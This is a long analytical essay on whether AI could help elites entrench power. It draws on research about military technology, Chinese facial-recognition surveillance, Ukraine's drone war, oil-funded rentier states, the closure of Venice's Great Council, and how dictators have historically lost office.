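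Better weapons have helped rulers for much longer. In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender traced the spread of military technology since the nineteenth century and found that autocracies with more modern weapons were less likely to become democracies, while economic development had the opposite effect. The British government had muskets and cavalry when it faced the riots before the 1832 reform. Many twentieth-century dictators acquired machine guns, tanks and aircraft while their countries were still poor, which left them much better armed than European rulers had been at a similar stage of development. Dictators who expect a revolt also have more reason to buy weapons, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Still, the finding suggests that AI weapons would strengthen an old trend of military technology helping autocrats keep power.

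### Surveillance that stops the crowd from forming

Even without robot soldiers, a government can avoid the risk that East Germany's leaders faced in Leipzig. If the police can identify organisers early and make everyone else afraid to attend, no crowd gathers, so soldiers don't have to decide whether to shoot.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in *AI-tocracy*. They compared news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition AI. People protest more on fine days, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Good weather increased unrest by less in areas where the police had bought more of it.

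They also found that companies with police contracts went on to develop more software for both the government and private customers. In this industry, autocrats' fear of unrest led them to fund innovation, though they may stifle growth elsewhere, as Acemoglu and Robinson expect.

Surveillance can also replace concessions. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese local governments with digital surveillance arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. A government that can identify its opponents can punish those few people and no longer needs to spend as much to keep everyone else content. Beraja and colleagues reported in a later paper on the AI trade that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest.

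These methods have limits. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, despite the world's largest network of cameras. Police later used phone records to trace some protesters, but within weeks the government dropped most of the rules. Economic damage and the spread of the virus also pushed the government to drop them, so the protests may not have been decisive. But they show that surveillance works less well when very many people share a grievance and act at once, because the police then have too many suspects to pursue, unless AI can do much of the investigating as well as the watching.

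### How many people a drone war needs

The war in Ukraine has tested whether machines are making soldiers unnecessary. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Ukraine aimed to build a million in 2024, and drones later caused most of the casualties on both sides. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones.

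Yet people operated those machines from a distance, and both armies remained huge. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers. Ukraine was still badly short of people, despite having some of the world's most advanced drone forces. By then it had already lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were wanted for avoiding mobilisation.

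Drones need pilots, mechanics and drivers, and infantry still have to hold ground. Ferguson argues that when two sides have similar technology and fight for survival, neither can win with machines alone, so both need large numbers of people. His argument fits Ukraine well but applies less to countries at peace, where armed forces have continued to shrink. The whole American military had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, roughly as many as the army alone had in 1955. Better software could also let one pilot control many drones, which would weaken the argument even in a major war.

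The war also doesn't show how many people a government would need to control its own citizens, who have no artillery, air defences or electronic jammers. Gartzke (2019) predicted in *Blood and robots* that replacing soldiers with machines would weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians. Like a rifleman, a drone pilot can refuse an order, but protesters cannot talk to him, offer him food or recognise him as a neighbour's son. A government could therefore be freed from much of the restraint that soldiers impose at home while it still needed hundreds of thousands of people to fight a foreign army.

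Russia also shows that a ruler can raise a large army without sharing power. In the autumn of 2022 it called up about 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. The government then relied mainly on volunteers, attracted by signing bonuses worth many times the average monthly wage. In Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, soldiers need the vote because they cannot trust the elite to pay them after the war. A bonus paid on signing removes much of that problem if the ruler has the money, which Russia did partly because it exports oil and gas.

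## What oil states show about rulers who do not depend on taxpayers

Oil and gas income helped Russia pay its soldiers in advance. In several Gulf monarchies, it pays for nearly everything the government does. These countries are the closest examples of how a government behaves when it doesn't depend on its people's work, although their rulers still need people to guard them and run the administration. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they live mainly on income from a resource, often sold abroad, and raise little by taxing their people's work.

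### How oil money replaces taxpayers

Economists use "rent" for income that comes more from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, than from effort. Every economy has some rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, reserves the term "rentier state" for countries where rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people generate them, and the government receives most of them. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all these conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers.

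*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how oil income is thought to protect a dictator. Oil brings in a great deal of money that the government does not have to raise through taxes, so it can keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say. The government also spends heavily on the armed forces, which suppress those who still demand one.

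Much of the spending takes the form of favours. In the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait won over leading families by buying their land at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Later, almost any citizen of a Gulf state who wanted a government job could get one. Foreigners needed a local sponsor to do business, so a citizen could earn money by lending his name. As Beblawi points out, citizenship became a source of income, and people whose income comes from the ruler have a lot to lose by opposing him. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new benefits, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

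The link between taxes and political rights is weaker than the theory suggests. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in 2020, but Saudis still do not elect a national parliament. Shoppers cannot easily refuse to pay a sales tax, so the tax gave Saudis little bargaining power.

Gulf rulers also need a lot of labour, but they can import it. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They cannot vote, and either government can deport them if they strike. Citizens therefore have little leverage as workers. Foreign workers already give these rulers part of the independence from citizens' labour that AI might give rulers elsewhere.

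### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested the theory using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income and religion. But comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there, and the conditions that made it a monarchy may also explain why it remains one.

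Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. Only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that natural resources do not generally harm democracy.

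Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Their main objection is that comparing an oil state only with its own past cannot show what oil may have prevented. That requires a comparison with countries without oil. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 between 1975 and 2005, while the average for countries without oil rises from 40 to 70. The oil state has become more democratic, so oil looks harmless, but the state has gained 20 points less than the other countries. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when democracy spread quickly in most of the world and more slowly in oil states.

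Haber and Menaldo also ran tests that included countries without oil, but these assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries, when it could have had hardly any for most of that time. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in today's terms, until Mexico in 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments seized the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

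Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy once they allowed its effect to differ before and after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Allowing for this change tests the theory better, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because the records of when each government took control of its oil are too poor.

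The effect is smaller than the term "resource curse" suggests. In one of their models, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they date the change to 1984 instead of 1980, the score falls by nearly five points. They believe these averages understate how much oil helps dictators, because the averages include democracies, and other studies found that oil does not harm democracies on average. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and also concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

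If oil money keeps dictators in power, their hold on power should weaken when that money runs out. Andersen and colleagues followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Government revenue had fallen by about 10 per cent of national income, protests for democracy had become more common, and elections had become more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, perhaps because they could no longer afford it. But most of these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Those whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind the rest of the world in democracy, and after the peak the gap, on average, stopped growing but did not close.

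### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Rentier theory predicts that a ruler who does not need taxpayers will spend money on them to buy their goodwill. Selectorate theory and the work of Acemoglu and Robinson predict that he will neglect them, because healthy and educated people would bring him little extra revenue and might organise against him. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) shows that both happen.

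Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Infant mortality excludes deaths after the first birthday, so the gap in child mortality may be even wider. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, so its government had less time, but President Teodoro Obiang's small circle also kept most of the money.

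Oil alone did not make Oman's government generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil money began to arrive in the 1960s, spent 75 per cent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 per cent on health and 0.8 per cent on education. He thought schools caused rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then he faced a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar, whose leaders turned to Marxism and sought to overthrow all the Gulf monarchies. In 1970 a second group attacked towns in the north. British officials feared that the government would fall, and they backed a coup by the sultan's son, Qaboos.

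Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. He could pay for both soldiers and schools, while a poorer ruler would have had to choose between them. He had defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where an organised mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and access to health care became more equal. Similar movements in countries with little oil brought no consistent improvement. Separatist movements didn't either, probably because public services are unlikely to satisfy a region that wants independence. The result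 held only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand that governments share wealth. Rulers became more repressive after all these threats, so more schooling usually came with more policing.

Striking oil does not usually lead to neglect as severe as Equatorial Guinea's. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. On average, these countries became richer, education improved and infant mortality fell, but their democratic institutions weakened.

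Oman also offers some evidence on whether a ruler keeps providing for his people once he is safe. The left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept paying for good public services for decades. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting such services would give opponents a cause to unite around. The fear of protest never vanished entirely, and when Omanis demonstrated in 2011, Qaboos responded within days by promising 50,000 jobs.

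### Democracies that found oil

When Norway discovered a large oilfield in 1969, it had been independent since 1905 and nearly all its adults had been able to vote since 1913. It also had honest officials and a free press. The government takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and saves most of the money in a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Parliament normally spends only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Norwegians therefore still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, and the government still depends on these taxes to fund most public services.

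Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana and Norway as countries that did well while others with great mineral wealth did badly. Botswana has held elections since it became independent in 1966, shortly before geologists found its diamonds. In 2024, after diamond sales slumped, voters removed the party that had won every previous election and governed for 58 years.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier democracy protects a country from becoming less democratic after oil discoveries. They compared each of 12 developing countries with an artificial twin, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched its democracy score before its oil discoveries peaked. India's twin, for example, was about half Japan and two-fifths Costa Rica. They argue that rulers have more reason to guard what is left after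 the peak. Most of the 12 later became less democratic than their twins. On a scale from −10 to 10, Cameroon ended at −4 and its twin at 6. India and Colombia, the only two that were already highly democratic, showed no clear effect.

This is weak support for the idea that democracies are safe, because it rests on two countries that were not rentier states. Before discoveries peaked, natural resources supplied about 2 per cent of India's national income and 7 per cent of Colombia's, so both governments still needed their taxpayers. Venezuela is harder to reconcile with the idea. It had been a democracy for forty years and relied heavily on oil when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. Over the next two decades, he and his successor used the oil company to fund their supporters while they took control of the courts and the electoral authorities. Falling oil prices had already discredited the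 older parties, so oil money was not the only cause. But Venezuela shows that several decades of elections do not guarantee Norway's result.

### Whether AI income would work like oil income

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues misapply rentier theory when they warn about states that live on taxes from AI. The rentier states Beblawi described draw their income from abroad, and their governments own the oil. A democracy that taxed private AI companies would be taxing its own economy, and it would need their owners to pay. Even in Norway, where the state controls much of the oil, the government needs voters' consent and private companies' help.

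Beblawi excluded income earned at home because a landlord can collect rent only if his tenants earn something. Domestic rent therefore depends on people who produce, and a government has to take account of them. In a largely automated economy, however, an AI company's customers could be other companies that employ hardly anyone. The economy would still be productive even though few people contributed to it. Domestic income could then make a government as independent of most of its citizens as foreign income does now.

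Goldstein and Salib's argument about ownership is stronger, since oil did no visible harm to democracy while private foreign companies kept much of the profit. But ownership can change quickly, and governments took nearly all of that profit within about 15 years. Beblawi expected the few people who control a large rent either to seize political power or to lose the rent to whoever already holds power. A government that nationalised its AI companies would come much closer to the Gulf model, even if it did so to pay everyone a dividend.

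The study of declining oil production partly supports Drago and Laine's point that oil runs out and AI does not, since many dictatorships loosened their control only when oil money declined. But a government's share of AI income could also run out. Oil keeps for millions of years in the ground, while AI chips become obsolete within a few years and rivals can overtake a leading model within months. A ruler would have to keep buying equipment and hiring or automating researchers, and foreign suppliers could cut him off.

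Their stronger argument is that AI could replace officials and police, whereas oil only provides the money to pay them. Sultan Said had oil revenue and spent most of it on defence, but his son and the British officers he relied on removed him. Oil also leaves rulers heavily dependent on a few workers. Strikers cut Iran's oil output by more than four-fifths in the months before the Shah fled in January 1979. Chávez survived a similar strike in 2002 and 2003 by dismissing about 18,000 oil workers and running the industry without them, but its output suffered badly. AI that could maintain its own data centres would let a ruler dismiss striking workers without losing output.

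If Eibl and Hertog are right about why some oil-rich rulers are generous, automated policing would also remove their reason to be. People in Oman who had never joined the rebels got schools because the rebels might have taken the capital. A ruler whose cameras and drones could stop such a movement from forming would be freer to behave like Obiang. He might still be generous, since oil-rich rulers buy peace partly because it costs them so little, and a ruler made far richer by AI could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of his income.

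The comparison fits best where a dictatorship owns the computers, sells their output abroad and needs few people to run them. Some oil states could reach that position early. Abu Dhabi, for example, is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla argues that Gulf economies have already moved beyond oil and rents, but the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, maintains that the rentier model persists. Profits from AI could sustain it after demand for oil falls.

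The comparison with oil states fits worst in a democracy that has several private AI companies and where most people still work. Such a country would become more like an oil state if its government took over the companies, or if taxes on them replaced most taxes on wages and spending. It could try to copy Norway by saving the AI revenue and continuing to rely on ordinary taxpayers. But Norway could do this because its people had jobs outside the oil industry. If AI took most jobs, the country would have few wages left to tax.

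## How ruling groups have kept newcomers out

Oil money mostly went to governments that already held power, whereas long-distance trade, factories and now AI have tended to enrich private individuals first. To become a lasting ruling group, those individuals have had to gain political power and stop later arrivals from doing the same. Medieval Venice is an unusually well-documented example because lists of its council members survive, along with many of its trading contracts and marriage records.

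### How Venice's merchants rose and then closed their council

In August 1199 a Venetian named Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a slave, set off to trade in Constantinople with 300 pounds of silver pennies, all supplied by an investor. Under their contract, a kind of partnership called a *colleganza*, the investor bore any trading loss and took three-quarters of the profit, while Stagnario did the work and kept a quarter. These contracts let men without capital enter a trade in which a good voyage could double the money. By 1207 Stagnario held public office in Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages.

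In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) argue that merchants enriched by trade transformed Venice's government. From 810 to 1032 every doge, the city's elected ruler, was related to another doge. None of the new merchants was strong enough to challenge a doge alone, but together they were. After 1032 doges no longer chose their successors. In 1172 a crowd killed a doge who had returned from a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading merchant families set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Within twenty years the doge could do almost nothing without the consent of a smaller council that the Great Council elected.

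English merchants later restrained their king in much the same way. But in Venice, trade also threatened the families who had already gained power. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from the Great Council's membership lists for 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the end, and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. The Falier, who had supplied two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

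Venice's leading families tried four times between 1286 and 1296 to restrict membership of the Great Council, and succeeded on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could now return with 12 votes from a committee of 40 that the older families controlled. Outsiders found it much harder to get in. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had.

The nobles then restricted trade. In the 1320s the state took over the galleys that carried silk, spices and bullion, and leased them at auctions where only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth, which would have stopped the young Stagnario from trading abroad. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving partnership contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. This fall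 could reflect which notaries' records survive, since different notaries may have served different customers. But the commoners' share also fell, from 16 to 3 per cent, in contracts that a single priest drew up before and after the law.

Over the next two centuries the galley trade passed to a shrinking group of nobles, who pooled their capital through marriage. In 1502 a Priuli daughter, the widow of a Pesaro, married his brother. Two years later the two families controlled all three galleys in the convoy to Flanders. Between 1495 and 1529 twelve families accounted for about half of all galley shares.

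### Why the excluded could not reopen it

In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited outside. The nobles had learned of the plot and executed all twelve that night. An armed uprising in June 1310 failed after a defector betrayed it and a storm cut communications between the rebels. Puga and Trefler think the closure probably provoked these revolts, though some historians attribute them to personal or family feuds.

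Venice's nobles responded with force and concessions. Within weeks of the 1310 uprising they created the Council of Ten, a secret committee that hunted down the rebels and later acquired its own police. They had also been admitting families who might have led further revolts. Of the 257 families in the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the council's closure. Membership grew from about 415 to about 950.

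A simple model explains why the nobles admitted more families before they restricted trade. Suppose that each insider counts for k outsiders in a fight, because insiders control the police. Closing the council harms mainly the middling merchants who hope to enter it. If insiders are a share H of the population and these merchants a share M, the closure survives when kH is greater than M. With k at 3, insiders who make up 15 per cent of the population can defeat merchants who make up 35 per cent. But restricting trade also harms the poor, who lose their chance to travel for richer investors. The insiders must then be able to defeat everyone else, which requires their share of the population to exceed

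1 / (1 + k)

With k at 3, the elite needs more than a quarter of the population on its side, so it has to let some outsiders in. These shares are illustrative, since Venice's real nobility was much smaller. By the same formula, if police drones and surveillance raised k to 99, an elite of just over 1 per cent could exclude everyone else without buying anyone off.

The families who joined the council during the closure gained votes and status but little of the galley trade. Many nobles were poor by the late fourteenth century. In 1367 they used their votes to require the council's approval for all candidates for government jobs, and the state later reserved some of these jobs for poor nobles. The richest families opposed the 1367 law, but they also feared that poor nobles might revolt. Citizens who lived on state payments in an automated economy would have votes too, but they might not be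 able to credibly threaten a revolt.

### How Southern planters survived the loss of slavery

Venice's elite wrote its privileges into law. An elite that loses such privileges can sometimes keep the benefits by other means. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains this by comparing what each person has at stake.

Suppose ten landowners employ 1,000 workers, who each produce output worth 100 a year. In a free labour market, the workers receive all of it. If the landowners can hold wages down by force, a tenth of the output is lost through inefficiency, and the workers get 60 per cent of the rest. Each worker then earns 54 instead of 100, and each landowner gains 3,600. A worker would pay at most 46 a year to change the rules and may hope that the other 999 will pay instead, while a landowner has nearly eighty times as much to gain from keeping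 the rules and only nine others to rely on.

Now suppose the workers get the vote, and the landowners could cancel that advantage by spending 100 on bribes, lobbying or armed men. If a dollar buys as much influence as before, each landowner spends 10 more, and the old wage rules are as likely to survive as they were under dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson call a system a "captured democracy" when elections continue but the elite still gets the economic rules it wants.

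The main example is the American South. Congress gave Black men there the vote after the Civil War, but planters kept most of the land. They and their allies used violence to keep Black men from voting and laws to make it harder for workers to leave. From 1890, Southern states also disenfranchised most Black voters by law, through poll taxes and literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The plantation economy, with its low wages and poor schools, survived until the middle of the twentieth century.

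The model predicts that a moderate increase in citizens' legal power can leave them worse off, because the elite then has more to lose from democracy and spends more to defeat it. A large enough increase makes citizens better off, because the elite no longer gains by spending against it. This prediction is especially relevant to plans for taxing AI. California's billionaires reacted to a proposed one-time tax much as the model predicts, by financing a permanent ban on similar taxes.

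The exact offset depends on assumptions that will often be wrong. Bribery and violence may work less well in a democracy with honest courts. The model also treats citizens' success in organising as luck, whereas Black Southerners deliberately built a movement over decades. But the model helps explain why some reforms last. After 1688 the English Parliament limited the king and also abolished trading monopolies, so his allies lost both legal power and the money to win it back. In the South, Congress changed who could vote but left the plantations intact. By this reasoning, a law that gave citizens more say over AI would last longer if it also reduced what a few owners could gain by overturning it.

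### Why some rulers feared railways

Rulers can also keep newcomers out by stopping them from getting rich. This is puzzling, because a ruler could instead allow new industries and tax them. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that a new technology may enrich a ruler's rivals or bring discontented workers together in cities. The ruler must then weigh a larger income against a greater risk of losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

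In an example that fits their model, the technology raises the ruler's income from 100 to 120. The ruler's expected income is the income multiplied by the chance of still being in power to collect it.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if he blocks it | Chance of staying if he allows it | Expected income if he blocks it | Expected income if he allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals | 30% | 50% | 30 | 60 |
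| Fairly secure | 90% | 70% | 90 | 84 |
| Completely secure | 100% | 100% | 100 | 120 |

A ruler with strong rivals allows new technology because people would replace him if he held back growth. A completely secure ruler allows it because he has nothing to fear. Only a fairly secure ruler blocks it, because his power depends on arrangements that the technology would disrupt.

Acemoglu and Robinson place nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary in the middle row. Shchukin notes that Nicholas I of Russia and Francis I of Austria both restrained railway building. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria's government came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Between 1800 and 1913 industrial output per person rose about sevenfold in Britain but only about threefold in Russia. Russia's rulers changed their minds after Britain and France defeated them in the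 Crimean War in 1856, because a backward economy could now lose them the next war. Industry then brought the unrest they had feared, and revolution broke out in 1905.

The evidence for this theory is thin, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their own reading of these cases speculative. Nicholas I did build a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851 and could carry troops as well as goods. It is also hard to tell how secure a ruler felt except from what he did. Acemoglu and Robinson treat Britain's landowners as secure enough to welcome industry, but elsewhere they argue that the same class extended the vote in 1832 because it feared revolution.

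### When a new technology makes rulers safer

In this model, a new technology never makes a ruler harder to remove, but AI might. If automated policing raised the fairly secure ruler's chance of staying in power from 90 to 95 per cent, his expected income would be 114 with the technology and 90 without it, so he would have good reason to adopt it quickly. Chinese police forces behaved this way when they bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest.

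Rulers can also be selective about new technology, as Nicholas I was with his railway. China promotes AI for industry and policing, but since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A government that feared its citizens would probably speed up AI surveillance and restrict AI that helps people organise.

Foreign rivalry gives governments another reason to hurry. In the unlikely scenario that Carvalho explores, they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to avoid falling behind. The companies could then buy up much of the economy while the state protected them for security reasons. Carvalho points out that if other industries relied on a company's AI, the company could punish a country by cutting off access, with an effect like a national strike. Owners would then have the leverage that workers had lost. This would work only if rivals could not catch up, since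 a country with other suppliers could switch.

### Elites who opened the door

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that most states in history kept the peace by dividing privileges among people who could otherwise have fought. A lord with a profitable monopoly had a reason to stay peaceful because he would lose it in a civil war. The monopoly was valuable only because others could not enter the trade. Even so, elites have sometimes given up exclusive privileges without a revolution.

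In their account, elites can admit newcomers once the law binds the powerful in their dealings with one another, organisations can outlive their founders, and the government controls everyone with weapons. An elite family may then find a general right, such as the right to form a company, safer than a privilege that the next ruler could cancel. Once the right no longer depends on who holds it, it is easier to extend to others.

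Until 1838, a bank in New York needed a charter from the state legislature, and the party in power gave charters to its friends, who supported the party in return. Each party feared that the other would use this system to stay in office permanently. In 1838 New York let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank, and in 1846 its new constitution favoured general rules for other companies too. From 1844, Britain let companies register without a special charter.

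Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that most white men in New York already had the vote, and that a banking panic in 1837 had made many of them furious. Both pressures probably mattered. Venice suggests that North and his co-authors' conditions make opening to newcomers possible but not certain. By the 1320s its nobles had lasting public bodies, a state-owned fleet and laws that bound even the doge, and they used all three to keep commoners out. Venice's leading families could agree among themselves on who belonged, while New York's politicians expected to lose office sooner or later.

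### How the United States broke up Standard Oil

Around 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, helped by secret discounts from the railways. Independent oil producers, farmers and small merchants demanded action. They had votes, money and newspapers, and one of the company's most damaging critics, the journalist Ida Tarbell, was an oil producer's daughter. Congress banned monopolies in the Sherman Act of 1890. President Theodore Roosevelt's government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company split into 34 companies.

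The break-up of Standard Oil supports Goldstein and Salib's view that democracies can deal with companies that become too powerful, at least when the government doesn't depend on the company to enforce the law. But it came 21 years after the Sherman Act passed. By then, new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had helped competitors reduce Standard Oil's market share to about two-thirds. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer than before as their price rose. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel.

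American courts are still cautious about breaking up monopolies. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. His decision may prove correct, but if a single AI company pulled far ahead, a remedy that took twenty years would probably come too late.

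### Criticisms of the institutional theory

Acemoglu and Robinson's work underlies much of this reasoning. When they and Simon Johnson won the Nobel economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) said their central claim was that political institutions fundamentally shape the wealth of nations. Arslanov (2016) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* is consistently biased in how it interprets its historical cases, contradicts current historical research in places, and gives too little weight to causes of growth other than inclusive institutions.

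The categories are also loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact. *Why Nations Fail* dates Venice's decline from the closure of its council, but Puga and Trefler report that the city was still a leading producer of woollen cloth in the mid-sixteenth century, more than two hundred years later. Acemoglu and Robinson also expect growth under extractive political institutions to run out, but they don't say when, so the prediction is hard to test against more than four decades of rapid growth in China.

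The trio's best-known study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), is also disputed. It argued that Europeans set up extractive institutions in colonies where disease killed many settlers, and that these places are poorer today as a result. David Albouy objected in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample had death rates borrowed from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign with soldiers in barracks. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that their result survived reasonable corrections. Edward Glaeser and colleagues had argued in 2004 that settlers also brought their education, which could explain the later wealth equally well.

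This weakens the hope, which many people draw from the theory, that a closed elite will eventually ruin its own economy. Venice's nobles ruled until 1797, five centuries after they began to close the council. It doesn't weaken the evidence that they shut others out, which rests on lists of names and contracts.

### Which of these conditions AI companies and governments meet

Elites kept newcomers out when they controlled both the source of wealth and the rules of entry, agreed on who belonged, and could defeat or absorb everyone else. They failed when their members feared being excluded by one another, when newcomers could find the source of wealth elsewhere, or when a higher authority overruled them, as Congress eventually overruled the Southern planters.

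AI companies meet only some of these conditions. The cost of chips and data centres keeps out founders without rich backers, much as the cost of fitting out a galley did. But the leading companies compete with one another, and developers such as China's DeepSeek publish models that others can build on. The companies also do not command police or decide who else may enter the industry.

A licensing rule that let only approved companies train the most powerful models might protect the public from dangerous systems and also protect existing companies from competition. Venice's 1324 law also had respectable purposes, including preventing tax evasion. Much would depend on whether any company that met published safety conditions could get a licence, as with New York's banks after 1838, or whether officials could choose among applicants.

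China's government is closer to the Venetian position. The Communist Party controls the police and the courts and can stop any company from operating. In 2002 it formally opened membership to private entrepreneurs, much as the Venetian nobles admitted rich outsiders. The Party has less control over the source of wealth, because the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips.

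The American government has the force and the legal power to restrict access to AI, but parties, courts and states compete for control of the government. It would resemble Venice's much more closely if one administration took a share of the leading companies' profits and also decided who else could buy their chips. The people who set the rules of entry would then lose money whenever they let in a competitor.

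## How ruling groups have lost power, and which causes AI could remove

Venice's nobles ruled for five centuries after they began to close their council, but few ruling groups have lasted nearly as long. Modern dictators have usually lost power much sooner, and mostly to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure, and he could establish the cause for 303 of them.

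| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts anyone in the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces as an insider. The 205 cases therefore include many military coups as well as removals by politicians, such as the replacement of Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964.

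Insiders also helped decide the outcome of some of the uprisings. In December 1989, after years of shortages, riots broke out in Timișoara, Romania. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, but the crowd demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered his security forces to clear the square. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the protesters. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and soldiers shot him after a summary trial. An army of machines that obeyed him would have protected him from both the crowd and his generals.

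Coups have become less common since the Cold War. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which updates Svolik's data to 2012, coups accounted for as many as half of autocrats' removals in the 1960s and 1970s but less than a tenth in recent years. The share of autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, when uprisings spread through the Arab world.

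### What happens to the regime

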